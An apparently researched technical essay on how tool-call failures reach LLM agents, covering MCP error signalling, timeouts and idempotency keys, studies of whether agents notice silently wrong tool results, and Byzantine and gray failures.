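The July 2026 revision of MCP added a field named `ttlMs`, which gives the lifetime of a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes it as modeled on HTTP's `Cache-Control` field. The revision's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also requires the field on lists of prompts, lists of resources (files or other data that a server offers for reading), and the contents of a resource, but not on the results of tool calls.

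### Where signals get lost

| Signal | Who receives it first | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status code from a web API | The wrapper | The wrapper ignores the code, or catches the exception and returns an empty list |
| MCP protocol error | The harness | The harness logs it and gives the model a blank result |
| Tool result with `isError` set to true | The harness | The harness passes on the text without the flag, and the text is vague |
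| Error text in a result marked as successful | The harness, which may not read it | The harness shortens the result before the model reads it |
| `Date` and `Age` | The wrapper | The wrapper passes on only the body |

Returning an empty list after a failure is probably the easiest of these mistakes to make. Suppose a calendar tool queries a database and the database refuses the connection. The database library throws an exception, which clearly signals the failure to the wrapper. But the wrapper's author was worried about crashes, so she made it catch every exception and return an empty list. The MCP server sends the list as a successful result, the harness records a success, and the model tells a user with five meetings on Thursday that she is free that day.

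She would have done better to write no error handling, at least with the TypeScript kit. The kit would have turned the exception into an error result and sent the model a message about a refused connection.

The signal can also be lost later, between the harness and the model. Suppose a weather server returns a protocol error. The harness logs the error, then gives the model an empty result because each call needs one. The failure is signaled to the harness but unsignaled to the model, and a tester who reads only the log will wrongly classify it as signaled to the model.

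This limits what we can learn from bug reports. An explicit error in an MCP issue was signaled between server and client, but the report usually doesn't show whether a model received it.

### What a caller can detect without a signal

A caller can detect a late answer without help from the service by using its own clock. The harness records when it sends a request and checks how much time has passed. This check requires no knowledge of the request's subject, such as weather or flights, and the harness's clock doesn't have to match the server's because it measures only an interval.

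Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that software set a time limit on every request and cancel the request when the limit passes. A server can send progress messages during a long task, and the caller may restart its timer each time one arrives. The caller should still enforce a maximum total wait, because otherwise a broken server that kept reporting progress could keep it waiting forever.

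Wrong content is harder to detect than a late response, which the caller can catch with a clock. To recognize that 72°F is wrong, the caller needs independent information about the weather in New York. A range check will catch 900°F, but a plausible wrong number will pass both range and schema checks. To catch it, the caller would need a second source, which might share the first one's fault. Experiments have also tested whether the model itself treats such results as suspect.

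A time limit detects failures from the caller instead of the service, and it can also raise false alarms. If a healthy tool needs 40 seconds and the limit is 30, the harness will report a failure every time. A longer limit avoids this but makes the agent wait longer when the tool really has stopped. A timeout shows only that no answer has arrived yet, not whether the tool did what the agent asked.

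### What may have happened after a timeout

Suppose an agent uses a payment tool to pay a plumber $80. The harness waits 30 seconds, receives nothing and gives up. The request may have been lost before reaching the server, in which case the plumber hasn't been paid. The server may have made the payment and sent a reply that got lost. Or the server may still be working and make the payment a few seconds later. The harness has the same information in all three cases. Retrying is right in the first case but pays the plumber twice in the other two.

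Cancelling the request doesn't tell the harness whether the payment went through, because under the protocol a late confirmation is either never sent or ignored. Over HTTP, the harness cancels by closing the connection. The server should then stop working on the request as soon as practical, but it may have already finished. It must not send anything further about the request, so a confirmation that was ready at 34 seconds never goes out. When the server runs on the same machine as the agent, the harness sends a cancellation message instead. The server may ignore the message if it has already finished, and the harness should ignore any response that arrives afterward.

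The July 2026 revision makes this harder in one respect by removing the option to resume a broken response stream, so a connection that drops mid-call loses the response. According to the list of changes, clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID". Read literally, this requires a harness to send the payment again. It may only mean that a client must use a new ID if it retries. Either way, the server can't use the ID to recognize the repeated request.

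The difficulty is that a tool call has an effect on the server and a response to the agent, and the two can disagree. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, make this precise by describing a call with four items:

- *a*, the action the agent sends
- *r*, the response it receives
- *S*, the true state of the world before the call
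- *S′*, the true state afterward

They call a tool atomic if *r* always faithfully reflects the change from *S* to *S′*, so that an action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. A timeout after the payment breaks this condition, because *S′* includes the payment but *r* is only the harness's error message.

The domain axis doesn't capture this well. The failure at the interface between the payment tool and the agent is a late or missing answer. The bank account is still correct at that point, and the agent's retry causes the damage.

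### Idempotency keys

Some actions are safe to repeat because doing them several times has the same effect as doing them once. Engineers call these actions idempotent. Asking for the weather and setting a customer's status to "active" are idempotent, but sending a message or making a payment is not.

An idempotency key can make these actions safe to repeat. The caller creates a unique label for the payment, such as `plumber-invoice-117`, and sends it with the request. The server stores the label with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same label, the server returns the stored outcome instead of paying again.

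This works only if the server supports it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", as quoted in TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*. A tool that supports idempotency keys therefore has to accept one as an ordinary argument. If a tool doesn't accept a key, the agent can't reliably mark a retry as a repeat.

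The key also has to identify the intended action. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. Their software reuses the key when it retries automatically. But if the model calls the tool again a little later, the rounded time may have changed, in which case the server will treat the request as new. And if a person wants to send two identical $80 payments within the same rounding interval, the second won't go through. It seems safer for the harness to give each intended action its own number and build the key from that.

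### An experiment on checking before retrying

Before retrying an action, a harness can also check whether it already happened. Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with four kinds of fault. The last column gives each fault's probability at the low, medium and high settings.

| Fault | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server starts or completes the action, but the response doesn't arrive in time | 5%, 20%, 35% |
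| Delayed visibility | The action succeeds, but a check shortly afterward returns the old state | 5%, 15%, 25% |
| Partial success | The server carries out only part of the action and may still report success | 3%, 10%, 15% |
| Conflict | Someone else has changed the data since the agent last read it, so the action fails | 2%, 5%, 10% |

The agent had two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate the customer and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to update an invoice row and create a matching record. The agent always ran on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

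The researchers compared plain retrying with a wrapper that checks before retrying. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits, then reads the system's state to look for the intended result. If it finds the result, it reports success. It retries only if the check shows that the action didn't happen, and then at most once, with an idempotency key. Each combination of task, fault level and method ran 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

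| Task | Faults | Success, plain retry | Success, checking first | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

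Checking first reduced duplicates in every row. According to the paper's summary, the reduction was significant in all settings, but the p-values in its table are 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at low and medium fault levels, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each cell has 25 runs, so one run changes a percentage by four points. Task success improved significantly only for the customer task at the high fault level.

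In the invoice rows, plain retrying at the high fault level succeeded in 96% of runs and duplicated something in 76% of them. A tester who checked only the final state would have rated that agent nearly perfect, so duplicates should be counted separately.

The success scores for the customer task are also generous. With checking, all 25 runs at the high level counted as successes, although a fifth of them contained duplicates and the task called for exactly one message. The paper's success formula for this task covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

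Some duplicates remained even with checking. Delayed visibility probably explains part of this, because a check that reads old data falsely indicates that the call failed and triggers a retry. The printed algorithm may also produce false failure reports. With one retry allowed, it sends the retry and then returns failure without reading the response. If the actual code does the same, the model would receive a failure report for a retry that worked, and it might call the tool again.

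A smaller follow-up experiment on the customer task at the medium fault level tested a version that checks but never retries. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and had duplicates in about 20%. The full wrapper, which checks and then retries, succeeded in about 72% and had duplicates in about 28%, while the rates for plain retrying were about 58% and 42%. So most of the benefit seems to come from the check. The paper warns against comparing these numbers with the main results because the configuration was different. In the main experiment, plain retrying succeeded in 84% of runs on the same task and fault level, so the results evidently depend a lot on the setup.

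The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the plain-retry agent was told to repeat failed calls without checking anything and to leave out idempotency keys. Its duplicate rates reflect those instructions, and an agent without them might sometimes check on its own.

### Which safeguard prevents which failure

Preventing duplicates is different from finding out what happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separated the two by removing safeguards one group at a time. Xu recorded 96 responses from two models in 24 constructed cases, then replayed the proposed tool calls under ten kinds of fault, such as crashes, lost responses and failed writes. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A separate log on the receiving side recorded what happened there.

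The full system wrote each action to a durable ledger before sending it. It also gave each action a fixed identity, from which it built an idempotency key that the receiving side respected. After a crash, it checked on the receiving side whether unfinished actions had taken effect (reconciliation). Three simpler configurations had none of these safeguards. They differed mainly in how they checked permissions, and the two stricter ones blocked unauthorized actions as well as the full system did.

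The clearest results come from a supplement of 100 trials per configuration in which the action succeeded but the response was lost or delayed. Xu designed it after the main experiment, whose records couldn't confirm that this fault had really occurred. These are the Linux results:

| Configuration | Trials with repeated effects | Trials in which the outcome stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler configurations | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
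| Full system without reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full system | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The middle row is the reason for the paper's title. With keys and a ledger but no reconciliation, the system never acted twice and never found out whether it had acted at all. If a customer asked about her refund, the agent could have told her only that it hadn't been issued more than once. The pattern was the same on Windows, with one trial missing.

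Whether a retry did damage also depended on the action. In the simpler configurations, every trial that added an alert or updated a ticket repeated the effect. Trials that moved a case from one status to another never did, because the receiving side accepted the change only if the case still had its old status. The second request was therefore correctly rejected, but an agent could easily take the rejection to mean that the change had failed.

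With the ledger and the functions that depend on it removed, the system still produced no duplicates, but it recovered correctly from 200 of 300 faults, compared with 300 of 300 for the full system. Xu removed four related functions at once, so the result doesn't show which matters most.

These safeguards slowed the full system to about 42 operations per second on Linux, compared with about 319 for the simplest configuration. They also created a new way for actions to get stuck, because the full system wouldn't mark an action as complete until it had stored sealed evidence of it. When Xu made that storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In 25 comparisons, both systems had acted exactly once, but only the simple one finished. Xu lets the system's builder decide whether to stop or continue in such a case.

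The trials aren't fully independent, because they reuse the same 24 cases and both platforms ran the same inputs. The paper is a single-author preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its code and full records aren't public.

Both studies used simulated tools that the researchers built, which limits how well their numbers apply to real tools. The researchers also chose how often or where faults occurred, so the results can't show how often agents send duplicate payments or messages in real use. Xu's receiving side always respected the idempotency key, which a real payment service might ignore or implement incorrectly. Mansoor and colleagues wrote a specific check for each of their two tasks, and they acknowledge that production systems would bring problems they didn't test, such as failed logins. Any tool, simulated or real, that can act and then lose its response can lead an agent to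 act twice. But the remedies need a tool that accepts a key or lets the agent look up what happened, and neither study measured how many public tools do.

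## Whether agents notice failures that carry no signal

When a tool returns a plausible wrong value on time and marks the call as successful, often only the model can catch the mistake before it reaches a person. Several research groups have tested how often models catch these mistakes.

### An experiment with four injected faults

Most agent benchmarks score only whether the agent finished the task, so they can't distinguish an agent that missed a problem from one that noticed it but couldn't get around it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the two separately.

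The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools are small programs that keep their own state, such as a file system, a trading account or a car. Kraishan sampled 24 tasks, each a conversation with typically five user requests, and put a layer of software between the agent and the tools. In each run with a fault, this software made one tool call go wrong in one of four ways:

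- **Timeout:** the agent received a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the agent received an error stating that the tool was unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the agent received an error rejecting an argument, as if someone had renamed it.
- **Wrong value:** the call succeeded, but the software altered the result and kept its form, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

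Only the value the agent received was wrong. The tool's own records stayed correct, and repeating the call would have returned the right answer.

The experiment tested six models, an ordinary model and a reasoning variant from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning variants write out their deliberation before answering. Each model ran every task twice under each of five conditions, four with a fault and one without, for a total of 240 runs. The two Claude models also repeated every run with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total across all models to 1,920. The analysis covers 1,694 runs, excluding 226 in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool.

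Another language model judged whether the agent had noticed a fault. It read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also coded 92 of the runs by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.69).

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a clean run |
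|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Across the three kinds of explicit error, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs. The three rates are within a point of each other even though the errors call for different responses, so agents seem to react to the error message itself. Timeouts and wrong values both typically occurred at the second step, so timing doesn't explain the gap between them. The 58.8% is fairly uncertain (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 71.2%) because the runs share only 24 tasks.

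### Why the experiment needs clean runs

An agent that complained about every tool result would score 100% on noticing faults, so the clean runs measure how often agents complain when nothing is wrong. In this experiment, agents did so 26.8% of the time.

Some complaints in clean runs are correct, because the simulated tools produce real errors, for example when a user hasn't logged in or doesn't have enough money. Agents reported a problem in 90% of these cases. Kraishan left them out of the 26.8%, which covers only the 306 clean runs where the call succeeded. Even that figure may include some sensible remarks. A successful call can return an unwelcome result, such as a nearly empty fuel tank, and the judging model could mistake a comment about the fuel for a complaint about the result.

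The baseline allows a rough correction. If agents would have complained in 26.8% of runs even without a fault, then wrong values prompted a complaint in (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the remaining runs. The same calculation gives about 88% for explicit errors. It assumes that the background complaints are unrelated to the fault, which may not be quite true, but 44% is probably closer than 58.8% to the real rate at which agents notice wrong values.

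### How a wrong value can leave the end state intact

The last column of the table compares the state of the tools at the end of a run, such as the files, bookings and balances, with the state the same model reached in a clean run. Two clean runs can also end in different states, since a language model may do the same task differently each time. They ended in the same state 63.3% of the time overall, ranging from 84.4% for the ordinary Claude model to 41.7% for three of the others.

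Only the missing tool clearly lowered the share of runs that matched the reference. With wrong values, 40% of runs ended differently from the reference, but almost as many did with no fault. Without the comparison to fault-free runs, all four faults would have looked harmful to a tester who expected every healthy run to match.

Wrong values look nearly harmless in this column, which covers only what agents change and misses wrong answers given to users. Suppose a user asks how much cash is in her trading account. The account holds $5,000, but the altered reply gives $7,000, and the agent passes that on. The run counts as a full recovery because the account still holds $5,000, as it would after a clean run, but the user now has the wrong figure. If she had asked the agent to invest half her cash, it would have bought $3,500 of stock instead of $2,500, and the end state would have been different.

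*Outcome Monitors* (2026), which injected faults based on production incidents, reports a similar pattern. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the task-completion test. A test of silent failures therefore has to check what the agent reports as well as what it does.

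Kraishan found that runs ended in the reference state 55.6% of the time when the agent had treated the result as a problem and 55.7% when it hadn't. That comparison is misleading because wrong values are both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least likely to change the end state. Among faults of the same type, noticing was associated with better odds of recovery (an odds ratio of 1.51). After further adjustment for the model used, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

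### Reasoning models and the limits of coding from text

In 450 matched pairs of runs with faults, models that reason before acting were compared with their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not clearly differ (−2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.3 to 4.5).

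Kraishan suggests that deliberation may help a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a value. The result could also come from how the experiment measured noticing, because an agent that noticed something but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. If the judge sees only the visible message, a reasoning model that spots a problem while deliberating and works around it without saying so will appear to notice less and replan more, as Kraishan found.

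Changing the plan isn't always an improvement either. The experiment counted any change of tool or arguments after the failed call as a change of plan. Repeating the same call didn't count, though it may be the best next step after a timeout or a suspicious reading.

The difference in noticing also varied by model family, at 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek difference wasn't statistically significant, and the Claude difference depended on the choice of analysis. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs of models are too few to support a general claim about reasoning.

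### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

The extra line in the Claude pair's prompt, which asked the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected, made almost no difference. The rate of noticing rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reasoning variant, and neither change was statistically significant. For wrong values alone, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

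An older experiment had a different result. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models of the time 300 arithmetic problems, each with an answer from a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong answer, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. The researchers then added a short disclaimer, "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers", and a request to verify the output. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step:

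| Model | Correct answers, no warning | Correct answers, with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

Kraishan suggests the difference arose because the models in the older study judged a single output on request, whereas the agents in the newer one had to notice an anomaly during a task while keeping track of a plan.

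This is plausible, but some older results suggest otherwise. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's answer, the purest case of judging on request, the disclaimer changed accuracy by between −3 and +9 points. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a simulated household robot, asking them to accept or reject the output of an object detector or an action planner. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer changed these scores by at most two points.

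The large gains came where a model could work out the right answer itself. For example, it can check a calculator's result for (2 + 3) × 5 by doing the arithmetic. It can't work out an account balance from the request alone, so when asked to check the reply, it can only compare the balance with whatever else is in its context. This difference may matter as much as whether the model is busy with a longer task.

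Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, had more success with a longer warning. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. The fault is either an explicit error or a wrong result in the correct format, and it either affects one call or persists for the rest of the run. The researchers measured recovery, which could mean retrying, switching to another tool, or stopping when the task had become impossible. Averaged over nine models, the recovery rates were:

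| | One call only | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong result, no error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The bottom row comes from subtracting the reported gaps of 53.75 and 20.54 percentage points. On average, agents recovered from explicit errors 37 percentage points more often than from wrong results. The gap is smaller for persistent faults because agents already struggled with persistent errors. These are recovery rates, so an agent that recognized a wrong result but then chose a bad alternative counts as a failure.

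The table shows runs with a prompt that warned agents about tool failures and described ways to recover. On tasks in which one call returned a wrong result, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's completion rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both models completed more than 70% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, so the prompt closed only part of the gap.

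This prompt probably worked better than Kraishan's because it also covered what to do after a failure. Some of ToolMaze's wrong results may be easier to spot, too. Its example of a silent failure is a negative stock count, which a model can recognize as wrong without other information.

### Whether the agent could have known

An agent can notice a wrong value only if something it has seen contradicts the value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens. In one of the faults it studies, an agent asks an airline's tool to change a reservation, and the tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again, but nothing forces it to do so before it tells the customer that her flight has changed.

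The researchers tested five models with this fault, each on cases it had already solved without a fault. The main analysis covers 141 runs. The table sorts them by when the agent saw the unchanged reservation. The run totals are calculated from the percentages reported for each model.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which the agent relied on the false confirmation |
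|---|---|---|
| Before first using the confirmation | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterward | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 17 of those runs, the agent had already seen evidence that the confirmation was false when it first used it. In the other 84, the agent hadn't looked in time, which is a different weakness from ignoring evidence and needs a different remedy.

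DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false confirmation in every run (30 and 25 runs, respectively). DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked up the reservation, and GPT-5.6 Terra looked it up in 20 runs, but too late. GPT-5.6 Luna looked it up first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation once.

The design of the tool also affected the result. In a paired check with four of the models, the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. The number of runs in which an agent reread it before using the confirmation fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which an agent relied on the confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

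The same distinction applies to Kraishan's 58.8%. The agent had evidence of a failure when the software dropped an item from a list the agent had just seen in full, but there may have been nothing to notice when the software altered a balance the agent was seeing for the first time. The result is a fair estimate of how often wrong values got past these agents in these tasks, but because the experiment didn't separate the two cases, it doesn't show how often the agents ignored a contradiction they could see.

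Agents can also miss an unsignaled failure when the evidence is in their context. In another *SSCBench* fault, the tool moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply. Agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. Catching the error required comparing the two dates, which nobody had asked the agents to do.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, recorded real e-commerce workflows and gave every model the same history up to the point where a tool returned either the right value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit failure. The model then continued on its own. Across ten models and 167 sets of these three variants, task success with the wrong value was roughly half that with the right value. Wrong values were also consistently harder to handle than explicit failures.

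Many agents in this study didn't suspect that the value was wrong. Some suspected it but never called the source again, and others called again but didn't use the corrected value in their answer. A light checking step made agents notice the error and call again more often, but it improved their final answers only a little.

The team deliberately left stale values out of the benchmark, although its list of error types includes them. An agent needs earlier or dated evidence to recognize that a once-correct value is out of date, and the agents in the benchmark had none. An agent that makes a single call to the `search` API in the running example has the same problem if the page it receives carries no date. Agents therefore probably notice stale answers less often than the measured rates for altered numbers and shortened lists, some of which clash with the context.

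### Checks outside the model

A separate program can check for wrong values when the model can't be relied on to catch them. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, simulated 100 tasks in which tools sometimes returned wrong but plausible output. They compared six versions of the software that runs the tool calls. The version with a verifier returned no undetected wrong answers, while the other five returned them in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases.

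With its verifier switched off, the researchers' own system had the highest rate, 17.6%. The system can diagnose a failure and choose a suitable repair, but only after a signal triggers it.

The perfect score came from a simulation with no live model, in which the researchers wrote both the errors and the criteria for a correct answer. They warn that the result doesn't carry over to open-ended use. In a separate test of 60 runs with a live model, the verifier raised the detection rate from 20.0% to 46.7%, but final success rose only from 29 of 30 runs to all 30.

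A check catches much less when it doesn't have the answer in advance. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* checks a tool's output against rules about what it should contain. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers in named fields, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text, and search results are mostly text.

### How far the results carry over

Kraishan used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Qwen3 models. The newest models in ToolMaze include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and *SSCBench* covers GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models. None of these three studies tested the stronger flagship models released in September 2026, so the 58.8% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for them.

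It isn't clear how much better stronger models would be at noticing unsignaled failures. Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with 17.85 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.88 points more recovery from faults. Six models show only a rough trend, and model generations differ in more than size. In the 2024 arithmetic experiment, larger models were much better than smaller ones at rejecting wrong answers. The differences between GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra also suggest that habitually looking things up before reporting them can matter a good deal.

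All of these environments are simulated or replayed, and the researchers chose the errors. Kraishan injected one wrong value per run, after which the tool worked normally, so repeating the call once would have exposed the error. Real faults often last longer, as most did in the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected. If the fault persists, an agent that repeats the call gets the same wrong answer and may become more confident in it. This may be part of why recovery in ToolMaze was lowest, at 17.6%, when the wrong result persisted.

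## Consistent and inconsistent: whether every caller sees the same failure

A failure is consistent if every caller sees the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. Repeating a call or comparing answers with another caller can expose a wrong value only if the answers differ.

Avižienis and colleagues apply this axis only "when a system has two or more users". Suppose two people's agents ask `get_weather` about New York while the thermometer is stuck at 72°F. Both get 72°F, so the failure is consistent. Now suppose the tool runs on two machines and only one reads the stuck thermometer. One agent gets 72°F and the other gets the true 41°F, so the failure is inconsistent. The failure would also be inconsistent if the agents got two different wrong temperatures.

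Consistent and inconsistent failures both require the service to be incorrect for at least one caller. Two callers who get different but correct answers, such as different but acceptable lists of results from a search tool, haven't run into a failure.

### When differing answers do more harm than a shared mistake

Suppose Ana and Ben have a meeting at two o'clock, and each asks an agent when it is. If the calendar tool returns three o'clock to both agents, Ana and Ben both arrive an hour late and can still hold the meeting if the room is free. If the tool returns two o'clock to Ana's agent and three o'clock to Ben's, Ana waits and leaves before Ben arrives, so she misses the meeting even though her agent got the right time.

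The differing answers did more harm because Ana and Ben had to act together. When callers act separately, a shared failure can be worse. A currency tool that gives every shop the wrong exchange rate overcharges more customers than one that misleads only a few shops.

Inconsistent failures are also called Byzantine failures. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which uses a story to describe computer components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. In the story, several generals surround a city and must agree on whether to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors.

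In the smallest interesting case, a commander gives orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Comparing orders doesn't help the lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 has an order to attack and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said to retreat. He would have the same information if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 2 were lying, and then he would have to attack, because the loyal generals must follow a loyal commander. Since he can't tell the two situations apart, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat.

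A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If the commander is loyal, at least two of a loyal lieutenant's three reports are true, so he follows the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they share the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, Lamport and colleagues proved that agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. Signed messages that nobody can forge remove this limit.

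The result matters for anyone who uses majority voting to make a system more reliable, because voting among several computers assumes that all the working ones start from the same input. Suppose a builder runs three copies of an agent on one question and takes the most common answer. If all three read the same stored search result, the vote can remove some of the model's mistakes but not the tool's. If each copy runs its own search, two of them may get an outdated page and outvote the one that got the current page.

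Callers can also disagree when they all receive the same input. The 1982 paper describes a faulty unit that sends a weak signal down a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Similarly, if a tool returns the delivery date "03/04/2026" to two agents, one may read it as March 4 and the other as April 3. The tool sent identical text, but the 2004 definition of service concerns what users perceive, and the two agents perceived different dates.

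### Who counts as an observer of a tool call

When an agent calls a tool, several parties might qualify as users in the 2004 sense.

Parallel sub-agents fit the definition well. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task, usually with its own context. Suppose a lead agent planning a conference trip asks one sub-agent to book a hotel and another to book flights. The sub-agents separately call an events tool for the dates, and it returns June 3 to 5 to one and June 10 to 12 to the other. As a result, the hotel is booked for the wrong week. The lead agent can catch the mismatch only if both sub-agents include the dates in their reports.

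Whether there are two observers also depends on the harness. If it stores the tool's first reply and gives it to both sub-agents, the tool has delivered only once, and both sub-agents get the same dates even if those dates are wrong. Storing the reply makes any failure consistent, which is probably worthwhile for a trip because one wrong set of dates is easier to correct than two.

Separate users' sessions are the clearest example of different callers, since each person's agent is a separate system. Disagreements between them are also the least likely to be noticed, because two customers who get different stock levels from the same shop rarely compare them, and a tester with one account sees only one of the answers. The shop could find the problem if it logs its replies.

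A builder who checks a tool by hand can unknowingly see different results from the agent. An early study, *Google Web APIs*, repeated the same queries through Google's ordinary search page and its API. The API searched a smaller index, and its fluctuations followed those of the search page some days later. Anyone using a browser to check what a program had received would therefore have been checking a different service. That API is long gone, but the same could happen with any product that serves people and programs from different indexes.

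Successive calls by one agent are the most doubtful case for the consistency axis. Under the 2004 definitions, a service is a sequence of states that the user perceives, so two replies to one agent are two items in that sequence. If a correct reply is followed by a wrong one, the service failed in between, and if the wrong reply came first, the service was restored. The axis doesn't apply in either case, because there is only one user, whose service changed over time.

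Treating each call as an observer stretches the definition, because a call is a request and not a system that receives anything. It makes some sense when a server keeps no memory of earlier calls, or when the harness has already removed the first reply from the model's context. But it also makes it easy to overlook that the world can change between calls. If a shop sells its last lamp between two calls, "one in stock" and "none in stock" are both correct. When two agents ask at the same moment, a change in stock can't explain different answers.

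The running example, in which one agent calls `search` twice and gets version 4.1 and then 4.0, is therefore an inconsistent failure only if each call counts as a separate observer. If two sub-agents had made one call each, the failure would be inconsistent without that assumption.

### Gray failure: when the monitor sees nothing wrong

An agent and the software that monitors its tools can also see different things, a problem cloud engineers call gray failure. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on their experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and reported in *Gray Failure* that the problem was behind most Azure incidents, though they didn't give counts.

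They define a gray failure as a case where at least one application that uses a system finds it unhealthy while the monitor watching the system finds it healthy. They call the monitor an "observer", a narrower use of the word than the one here.

| | The application sees no problem | The application sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor sees no problem** | No failure, or a fault too small to notice | Gray failure |
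| **The monitor sees a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | A failure both can see, such as a crash |

Many systems send a heartbeat, a regular message showing that they are still running. If the part that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the monitor reports a healthy system while clients get no answers. In one kind of Azure incident, virtual machines lost most of their network connection, for instance because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats still reached the monitor through the host machine, which bypassed the broken network, so there was no response until a customer complained.

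A monitor that fails to detect a problem can also make it worse. In another incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug kept the storage manager from detecting this. The manager kept sending it data until it crashed, then rebooted it and sent more. Eventually the system took the server out of service, which left less space on the others, and they began to fail in the same way.

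Agent tools can fail in the same way. Suppose a monitor requests an MCP server's list of tools once a minute, and the list always arrives. The server's `search` tool may still be reading an index that stopped updating three weeks ago. Listing the tools doesn't touch the index, so this check won't detect the problem. A better check would run a search with a known answer, such as one for a page that the operator publishes every morning. Huang and colleagues recommend probes like this, which imitate what applications do, and combining reports from many applications. They warn that too many probes can burden a system that is already performing poorly.

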